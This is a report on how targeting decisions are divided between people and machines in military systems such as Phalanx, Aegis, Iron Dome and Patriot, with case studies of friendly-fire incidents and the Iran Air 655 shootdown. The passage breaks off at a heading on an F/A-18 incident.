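# Autonomy in military and security systems already in use, and how much control people have over them

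## How targeting decisions are divided between people and machines

Armed forces already use weapons that, once switched on, select and strike targets on their own. Some of the guns that protect warships against missiles can work this way, and landmines do so in a very crude way. Armed forces also use software that proposes people, vehicles and buildings for others to attack. When asked about these systems, the governments that own them tend to say that a human decides.

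In spring 2026, after US forces had relied heavily on AI in the war with Iran, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas (2026) reports the remark in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* and adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. The Israeli military says that analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to strike, according to a summary by Outlook India.

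Human targeting decisions differ in what the person actually decides. A commander may study a particular building and judge that the likely harm to the neighbours is acceptable. An officer may glance at a recommendation on a screen and find nothing wrong with it. Sending a weapon to circle over a valley for two hours and hit anything that looks like a tank is also a human decision.

### The steps of an attack

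The "kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to checking the result of the strike. Armies divide it up differently, but it can be described in six steps: find, identify, choose, approve, fire and assess. A person or a machine can do each step, for example when an army is looking for a truck carrying a rocket launcher in a wood with a few farms around it.

| Step | A person does it | A machine does it |
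|---|---|---|
| Find | An analyst watching drone video notices a vehicle under the trees | Software scans the video and marks everything the size of a vehicle |
| Identify | The analyst recognises the launch tubes | Software compares the vehicle's shape and heat with stored examples and labels it a launcher |
| Choose | An officer picks this truck rather than two others | Software ranks the three trucks, or a weapon already in the air heads for the first one that fits |
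| Approve | A commander checks for farm workers nearby and gives the order | Software releases the weapon once its readings satisfy conditions that someone set earlier |
| Fire | A crew launches the weapon and steers it | The weapon launches on a signal from the software and steers itself |
| Assess | An analyst looks for wreckage in new pictures | Software compares pictures from before and after |

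Targeting tasks can be divided between people and machines in almost any way, and a machine can do many of them without the weapon being called autonomous. A bill in the U.S. Congress defines a "semi-autonomous" weapon as one meant to engage only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has already selected. The definition includes weapons that acquire, track and identify potential targets by themselves and then alert the operator to them. An officer could therefore truthfully say that a person selected a truck as a target, even if software had found it, labelled it and presented it as the only candidate.

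The software in the "identify" row is usually called automated target recognition. It compares sensor data with stored or learned patterns to label an object as a possible target. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes such software as working with arrays of pixels and learned statistical patterns, from which it gets probabilities. A system's target profile is the set of features, such as speed, shape, heat or radar signal, that it treats as marking a target. A profile describes a kind of object rather than a particular one. A profile that fits a rocket launcher might also fit a lorry carrying pipes, and a match on shape and heat does not show whether the crew is trying to surrender.

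### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines one as a weapon that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, sensor readings that match the target profile trigger the strike.

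The definition covers mines, the automatic guns that defend ships, and some loitering munitions, which are flying weapons that stay over an area until they find a target, then dive into it and explode. None of these needs AI. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has picked.

It is hardest to say whether a person or a machine selected the target when the instruction falls between "that truck" and "any truck of that kind". States have argued over such cases for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 1980. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, and adds that it still counts as autonomous if a human set the parameters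 of the target. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said in September 2026 that people have made the selection if those planning the attack have themselves determined the group of targets, for example a particular enemy formation. If they have named only a category, and the system works out which objects in it to strike, the system has made the selection. By that test, people have selected the targets if the instruction is "those three trucks in the clearing", but the system selects them if it is "any launcher in this wood".

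An earlier draft of the definition of autonomous weapons used only the verbs "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* says that whether to add "identify" became one of the most debated issues in a week of talks. Adding it could narrow the definition, because a weapon would have to perform three functions rather than two. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition.

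A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets, weapons or plans, while people give the order to strike. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes sense for a rule about weapons, but the definition is a poor guide to how much the machine contributes. A mine only explodes under pressure, while targeting software may find, identify and rank candidates across a whole country, leaving people to approve the targets and fire. An essay in War on the Rocks, a site on defence and foreign policy, describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. The person who approves a strike may never see targets that the software ranked low or reasons for doubt that it left out.

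### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and engineers often classify systems by the person's role in attacks. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop attacks once the system is active. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* applies the last two terms to categories in the US directive on autonomous weapons, which defines those categories mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets rather than by the technology's sophistication.

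The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are useful, but they are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India points out, and they say little about the quality of control. They describe a person's formal power to approve or stop an attack, but not what that person knows. An officer who sees a red box around a grainy shape and has twenty seconds to press a button is in the loop. A sailor who has watched an empty stretch of sea for an hour, with a full radar picture and a finger near the off switch, is only on the loop, but may well have a better understanding of what the weapon will do. The same weapon can also move from one category to another when its crew changes a setting.

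Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. According to the War on the Rocks essay, this bias is well documented and likely to grow as AI becomes more capable.

Close human involvement does not guarantee a good targeting decision. Ramos led a platoon of US Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Late in a long firefight, his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. No machine had chosen the target, but Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, though he grants that autonomous weapons may work in the open sky or at sea.

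### Four questions for every case

Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If that is the concern, knowing that someone pressed "approve" helps little in judging human control, and four other questions are more useful.

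1. Who or what picked the particular target? Someone may have picked "launchers" while the machine picked this launcher.
2. What could the person see? Raw video, a radar track and a bare label with a confidence score allow very different checks.
3. How long did the person have? The War on the Rocks essay takes the widely cited pace of a thousand strikes in a day against Iran and works out about 86 seconds per decision. That is an average for a whole force, and teams working in parallel would each have longer, so it shows the pressure on reviewers and does not measure any actual review.
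4. Could the person refuse, and did anyone ever do so? A right to refuse that nobody has used may mean that the proposals were excellent or that nobody really looked. Telling these apart requires knowing what happened to the bad proposals.

The last three questions concern whether review is independent, meaning that a person examines the underlying evidence and has the time and authority to reach a different conclusion. The first question is separate, because a person can thoroughly review a choice that a machine made.

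### Decisions made long before the attack

When many weapons fire, nobody sees the target or has time to decide whether to strike it. Defenders of these weapons argue that human control should be judged by an earlier decision, perhaps made hours before, when someone set the target profile, the area and how long the weapon would stay active.

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon and carry out the attack, although some enthusiasts write that machines "decide". But the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The ICRC concludes that when commanders activate the weapon, they must judge the lawfulness of every strike it could make, across the whole area and for the whole period, allowing for changes they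 could reasonably foresee. It thinks they can do that only if the weapon's use is tightly limited.

Several states accept this kind of control. Turkey told the UN group in September 2026 that references to human control and judgement should not require constant, direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. A few days later, at a preparatory meeting covered in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Austria answered that humans must always remain in control. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes a stricter position than Turkey, arguing that human input in earlier phases cannot replace control during use and that autonomous systems may therefore need to run at human speed.

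There is a good case for the permissive view in some settings. The War on the Rocks essay notes that automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention, but within narrow limits and against parameters that a person set in advance. An officer who orders a ship's gun to fire on anything small and very fast that comes straight at the ship has already made nearly every decision that matters, probably more calmly than anyone could with a missile seconds away. The ICRC itself reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The main exception it gives is mines.

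Setting a weapon's target criteria gives a person less control over a strike when more can change before it happens. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. Approving buses as targets was right at the time but is wrong by the time of the strike, and nobody is there to notice. For this reason the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships, and to forbid their use against people, whose status can change in a moment. Setting the criteria may therefore give a person strong control or almost none, depending on the kind of target, the size of the area and how long the weapon operates. Someone who approves strikes on any launcher in a particular wood for the next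 ten minutes, after checking that the farms there are empty, is making a decision about an attack, while someone who approves strikes on any launcher in a province until Friday is closer to guessing what the conditions will be.

### What the evidence can establish

The four questions are difficult to answer for a real strike because public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) observes. The available evidence varies greatly in quality.

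Official inquiries are usually the best source on what operators saw and when, because investigators have access to recordings, logs and witnesses. The US review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. But armed forces often investigate themselves and choose what to publish. Inquiries may also become less informative. The War on the Rocks essay warns that nobody can learn from a failure if they cannot trace how software nominated the target.

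A drone's wreckage is strong evidence of what it carried and can show what it was able to do, but investigators usually have to infer whether the crew had a given function switched on and what they meant to hit. After a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, investigators found an Nvidia computer in the remains and software that appeared to pick out a specific object by sight, probably propane tanks, once operators had steered the drone towards the station. According to Outlook India, which relayed a New York Times investigation, this assessment came from Ukrainian officials, specialists and forensic work, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

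Unnamed insiders are often the only source on everyday practice, such as how many seconds a check took or what happened to people who objected. Lyngaas relies on several of them to describe how Anthropic's AI model Claude flagged potential targets in Iran. Readers cannot check who these people are, what they could see or what grievances they hold. Their testimony deserves more weight when several independently agree on specifics, and still more when the armed force involved disputes the interpretation but not the facts.

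Claims by makers and owners are the weakest evidence of what happened in a particular attack. A manufacturer has a product to sell and may describe a capability that worked once, on a test range in good weather. A ministry's account of its own procedures describes what should happen. The United States has a written policy requiring appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but, as Outlook India notes, this does not establish that all US systems operate with the same degree of human involvement. Such statements are still useful because investigators can compare what the owner says should happen with logs, wreckage and testimony.

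## Automatic modes in ship and base defences: Phalanx, Aegis and Iron Dome

For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire by themselves, and officials have usually investigated when a ship's defences hit the wrong thing. The owners of these weapons are unusually open about their autonomy. Governments that use software to propose targets stress that a human decides, but the U.S. Navy advertises its Phalanx gun as the only deployed weapon of its kind that can search, evaluate, track and engage on its own. General Dynamics' *Naval Platform Systems* describes Phalanx as "completely autonomous". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx and the Aegis ship system among weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions, alongside the Army's Patriot, which shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

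### Phalanx

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre rotary gun with its own search radar, tracking radar and computer, all on one mount. It is a ship's last defence against anti-ship missiles. On land, the US Army uses it against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

The search radar scans the sky and sea around the ship. When it detects an object, the computer works out the object's range, speed and course, and checks whether it is getting closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could hit the ship. If the object meets these conditions, the tracking radar locks on and the gun follows the object until it comes within range. As the gun fires, the radar tracks both the rounds and the target, and the computer corrects the aim. When the target breaks up or stops meeting the conditions, the gun stops firing and the search starts again. In the original design, the target profile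 was a pattern of movement, and nothing in this sequence established what the object was or who owned it.

The crew decides beforehand which mode the gun is in and what limits it applies. In manual mode the gun does everything except fire, and a sailor presses the button to fire it. In automatic mode it fires on anything that meets the criteria, and the sailor can only make it hold fire. If the gun fires by mistake, the sailor can prevent the next burst but probably can't react in time to stop the first. General Dynamics gives a top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, so a one-second burst fires 75 rounds and continuous fire empties the magazine in about 21 seconds.

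The current version, Block 1B, also works against helicopters, small fast boats and drones. RTX, the present maker, says in *Last line of defense* that it has control stations where operators can watch and identify a target before engagement. So operators got a better view of targets as the system was extended to craft that might be innocent.

### Aegis

Aegis is a much larger system than Phalanx, and its missiles reach much farther. It connects the radars, computers, displays and missile launchers of a cruiser or destroyer. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, it can track more than 100 targets at once and operates "from detection to kill".

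The crew controls much of this through what the Navy calls doctrine statements. According to a training text on Integrated Publishing's site, these let an operator define parameters for the tactical situation and set automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. In an invented example, a statement could have the system treat an object as hostile and engage it if it is within 20 kilometres, below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres a second and heading for the ship. A more cautious captain could keep the same conditions but have the system only sound an alert.

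How much the system does without a person depends on the mode. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship crews' manuals, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. Broadly, a person orders each engagement in manual operation. In semiautomatic operation, the computers prepare the engagement and a person releases the weapon. In automatic operation, the computers release it if the target fits the doctrine, unless someone intervenes. Integrated Publishing's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes a similar choice in a related ship system, which either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and launches decoys itself. Aegis crews also have a switch that blocks all firing.

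Aegis does not identify the type of aircraft it is tracking. After an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised that ability and that identification was "still a matter for human judgment". He wrote this in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

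### Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome, made by the state-owned company Rafael, has protected towns and bases against rockets and shells since 2011. A radar detects the launch and tracks the rocket as it climbs, and a computer predicts where it will land. If that point is in open country, the battery can let the rocket fall. If it is in an area the military has marked for protection, the system proposes an interception and calculates where its missile should meet the rocket.

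A computer can predict where an unguided rocket will land because the rocket follows an almost fixed path once its motor burns out. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket at height *h* with upward speed *v* and horizontal speed *u* will stay in the air for another *t* = (*v* + √(*v*² + 2*gh*)) / *g* seconds, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, and will travel a further *u* × *t* metres. A rocket 2,000 metres up, climbing at 200 metres a second and moving forward at 300, has about 49 seconds left and will land roughly 14.7 kilometres further on. If the radar has the forward speed wrong by 1 per cent, the predicted landing point moves by almost 150 metres, which can put it in a street instead of a field. The real computer also has to allow for drag, and it keeps updating its estimate as the radar follows the rocket.

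Israeli officers have described soldiers at a console who confirm launches. Other public accounts describe a setting in which the battery fires by itself at rockets heading for protected areas. How often crews use each is not public. Even if a soldier confirms every launch, the software has already done most of the sorting, and the soldier has very little time because towns next to Gaza get about 15 seconds of warning. The more dangerous error, in which the computer wrongly expects a rocket to land in a field, may also go unreviewed.

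### The time budget

The curve of the Earth is a large part of why navies automate ship defences. A missile that flies just above the waves stays below the ship's radar horizon for most of its flight. The maximum distance at which the radar can detect it, in kilometres, is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the missile's height, both in metres. For an antenna at 15 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that distance is about 25 kilometres.

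| Distance left | Missile at 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | Missile at 850 m/s (about 2.5 times the speed of sound) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km, first detection | 83 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 2 km, inside gun range | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

These are the times until impact, but the crew has to act sooner. Suppose a captain wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 700 metres a second. The interceptor needs 7 seconds to get there, so it has to leave the ship within about 60 seconds of detection against the slower missile and about 16 against the faster one. In those 16 seconds, the radar has to confirm that the track is real, and the crew has to notice it, rule out a friendly aircraft and give the order. A good crew might manage this once, if they had nothing else to deal with.

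The Phalanx gun leaves even less time for a person to decide. Its rounds take two or three seconds to cover 2 kilometres, so a sailor has perhaps four or five seconds to look and fire at the slower missile, and no time at all with the faster one. In January 2024, US officials said that the destroyer USS Gravely had used its Phalanx on a Houthi cruise missile that came within about a mile of the ship. A subsonic missile covers that distance in about five seconds.

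The 1991 Gulf War gives some evidence of how well people cope with subsonic missiles, the easier kind to stop. Iraq fired two, both Silkworms, at the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait, and one fell into the sea. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other. She launched interceptors less than 50 seconds after her radar detected the attack, according to an Associated Press report quoted on the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* calls the shootdown the first successful interception of its kind in combat. But the naval historian Samuel Cox writes in *Operation Desert Storm, Part 7* that the Silkworm had already missed the Missouri, probably through Iraqi error, and was moving away from the ship when the interceptor hit it.

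A sailor who waits until a missile appears to consider whether to fire is usually too late to use the gun and often nearly too late to use the interceptors. Before then, a person can properly decide whether to put the system in automatic mode, given its location and the ships and aircraft nearby, and when to take it out of that mode.

### Two ways to get the mode wrong

In May 1987 a missile attack by an Iraqi warplane killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Her captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had kept the ship's Phalanx in manual mode so that it would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships in the crowded Gulf, and that he could not switch it to automatic in time. One source in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* put the launch at 11 miles away, about a minute's flight for a subsonic missile.

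The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reports doubts about Brindel's explanation. Unnamed sources say that the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, early enough for the crew to fire, and industry sources question his reasoning about friendly craft. These are press reports from early in the inquiry, and the mode may not have been the only thing that went wrong. Still, his worry about friendly ships was sensible. Four years later, rounds from another American ship's Phalanx hit the Missouri.

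On 25 February 1991, the day of the Silkworm attack, the frigate USS Jarrett was sailing two to three miles from the Missouri with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The Missouri fired chaff, which confuses a missile's radar. The Jarrett's Phalanx fired a burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit the battleship. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated about four hits, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. One round went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth. The department reports no casualties, but the Zombie Island blog says shrapnel wounded one sailor.

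The accounts also disagree on when this happened. The Pentagon puts it during the Silkworm attack, while The War Zone puts it in the afternoon, when there was no missile. In that account, Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, a British destroyer mistook the smoke for a launch and warned the other ships, and the Missouri fired chaff in response. If that is right, the gun's error followed from a human one.

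The Pentagon says that the gun "malfunctioned" but does not explain how. This can fairly be called a machine failure, since the gun should not identify a drifting cloud as an incoming missile. Procedure probably failed too, because the gun was in automatic mode near a friendly battleship at a time when that ship was likely to release something that confuses radar. The gun's criteria covered only the object in front of it and did not include what lay behind.

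### The A-6 in 1996

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri to shoot at with its Phalanx. The gun shot down the aircraft. Both aviators ejected, and the Yuugiri picked them up.

After Japanese forces accidentally shot down a U.S. Navy plane, a Japanese navy official at first spoke of a possible mechanical problem, according to an Associated Press story in The Virginian-Pilot, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). By October, Japanese investigators had instead blamed errors by the gunnery officer and the captain, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

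The distance between the aircraft and the target helps explain how this could happen. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, puts the aircraft's speed at 340 knots and the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed, the target reaches any given point about half a minute after the aircraft. The crew has to keep the gun from engaging the aircraft, which arrives first. Because the aircraft is larger than the target and moves at the same speed, a profile based on movement cannot tell them apart. Only the people on board the ship knew which one to spare, so the investigators were probably right to blame them, although a gun that could not recognise a friendly aircraft left no margin for their mistake. Phalanx has since acquired infrared and optical cameras, which The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S.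 Navy Plane* describes as a useful way to tell friend from foe by sight.

### Iran Air flight 655

In the worst of these incidents, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a routine flight to Dubai. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. Seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser's captain ordered his crew to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

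U.S. Department of Defense investigators reconstructed the seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. Early on, an operator queried the aircraft's transponder and got back a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The equipment receives replies from a set range, which the operator had set to the airfield and would have had to adjust by hand to follow the aircraft. He may well have picked up a military plane on the ground. From then on, the crew treated the contact as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room challenged the identification.

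The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired. His air-warfare officer wanted to engage at 20 miles, but Rogers held off because the ship's electronic sensors had found nothing to confirm the threat. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the sailor who relayed track data began to report that it was losing altitude, although his own console would have shown it climbing. By the end he was shouting. The air-warfare officer could have checked the report with a glance at his own console, but he passed it to the captain as fact. He later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

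Medical officers who advised the inquiry attributed the false reports to fatigue and stress, saying that a sailor who was certain he faced an attack may have perceived what he expected. The tapes showed that Aegis had measured the altitude correctly, but the large screens the captain watched could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. Crowe recommended changes to the displays.

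Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted this. He also thought the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe is right, the procedure was at least as dangerous as the misreading, because the crew had to assume that an airliner that did not answer the radio was hostile until shown otherwise, even though its pilots may not have known that anyone was calling them.

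The first official account was badly wrong. Crowe said that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was flying slower, climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. No one faced disciplinary action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

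### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea, the Harry S. Truman. The group had arrived a week earlier. Hours after the carrier's first strikes on Yemen, the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles, sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. One of the Gettysburg's missiles destroyed a jet, whose crew survived. The other passed close enough to shake the second jet, whose crew watched the missile fall into the sea, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

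The Navy published its findings in December 2025. In a summary reposted by SeaWaves, it attributed the misidentification and the firing to too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. "Forceful backup" is a naval term for crew members checking each other and speaking up when something looks wrong, which the Vincennes crew had also failed to do. The 152-page investigation also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

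The Navy therefore mainly blames people and organisation, and says that equipment made their job harder. It does not blame an automatic mode. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

### Is missile defence a special case?

Supporters of automatic defences make a good case that these systems should have more freedom than other autonomous weapons, and US policy gives them a lighter review. Almost nothing civilian flies a few metres above the sea at 300 metres a second straight towards a warship. The gun destroys a machine, usually with few civilians nearby, and the people who would die if it did not fire are on the ship. The attack on the Stark shows what can happen when a ship's defences do not fire. Israel's military says that Iron Dome stops around 90 per cent of the rockets it engages, and although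 the physicist Theodore Postol disputed such figures for its early years, the system has almost certainly saved lives. Human control is also not always safer. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner even though their consoles showed its correct altitude and they had seven minutes to check it.

But these ships wrongly fired on an airliner, two kinds of naval aircraft and a cloud of chaff with a battleship behind it. The argument from narrow profiles covers missiles, but not everything an anti-missile weapon can shoot at, and it does not address where the rounds go if they miss. Flight 655, which was above 13,000 feet and climbing, would not have matched a doctrine statement written for sea-skimming missiles, but it would have matched one written for unidentified aircraft closing on the ship.

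Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so its designers make the important choices. The displays on the Vincennes support this argument. The Stark and the Jarrett fit it less well, because both ships carried the same type of gun but had it on different settings. A captain still has a great deal to decide, provided that he knows what else is in the area and adjusts the setting as that changes.

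Attack drones are making it harder to tell threats from harmless aircraft. A cheap drone may fly no faster than a light aircraft, so a crew that wants an automatic defence against drones has to lower the minimum speed in the target profile, and more harmless objects then fit it. In the Red Sea, the Gettysburg's crew had to watch for drones and cruise missiles while friendly jets approached the carrier to land.

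## The Patriot friendly-fire shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice reported enemy missiles where there were none. Soldiers trusted the reports, and Patriot interceptors killed three British and American airmen. The first error was the system's, unlike when the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner 15 years earlier. In that case, the crew got the aircraft's altitude wrong even though the ship's computers had it right.

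### How a Patriot battery classifies an object

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches a screen. The battery can engage aircraft, cruise missiles, short-range ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals such as the battery's own. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the US Air Force has operational control over them.

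Once the radar has found an object, the computer creates a track, a record of the object's position, speed and course that it continuously updates. It compares the track with the flight profiles of known threats and assigns the object a type. The crew sees a symbol for that type on the screen, not an image of the object.

Friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should prevent mistakes. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. In Iraq, all coalition aircraft used IFF's unencrypted Mode 1, and military aircraft also had the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because neither a missile nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder replies. The Patriot software still counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of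 a hostile missile.

After classification, the crew's role depends on the operating mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode but can only veto launches in automatic mode, as with the Aegis modes of the same names. In either mode, the operator can abort an interceptor in flight.

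An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed little more than permission to start. That made sense in a nuclear war, at heights where there was almost nothing else to hit, but Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through each step.

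### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, where a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As one of the Tornados began its descent, the crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

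A Royal Air Force board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's target profile for anti-radiation missiles was far too wide. Its programmers had based it on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land fitted it. The board thought the profile should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

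The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, which concentrated on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that it fired without a person. The board thought a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

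The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it had responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. The Patriot battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, which the board also counted as a contributory factor. If a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder, though, loading those codes would not have saved the aircraft.

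The American inquiry found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the failed transponder had led the system to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its rules. Both inquiries found that the crew followed procedure. The British board explains more convincingly why that was not enough, because transponders do fail, and a procedure that treats a missing signal as a sign of an enemy missile will sooner or later kill a friendly crew.

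It is not entirely clear which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes the crew making the decision and launching the missile, while Hawley's account implies that batteries were using automatic mode at the time. In either mode, the crew could have prevented the launch and had a minute to do so. But their only evidence was the symbol and the missing reply, and the Army had taught them to trust both.

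### The American F-16

The next day, 24 March, a radar on the ground locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Central Command in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the pilot may have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one and had done the right thing. The newspaper's *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* describes the battery as preparing to fire. It is much less well established than for the Tornado what the soldiers' screen showed and how long they had.

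According to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), the crew had left the radar and launcher on automatic while sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. If so, nobody was supervising the battery when it tracked the jet. But the site gives no source for this, and its account remains unconfirmed. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) carried a simpler explanation for why nobody was hurt, from an unnamed defence official who told the news agency AFP that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

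### The American F/A-18

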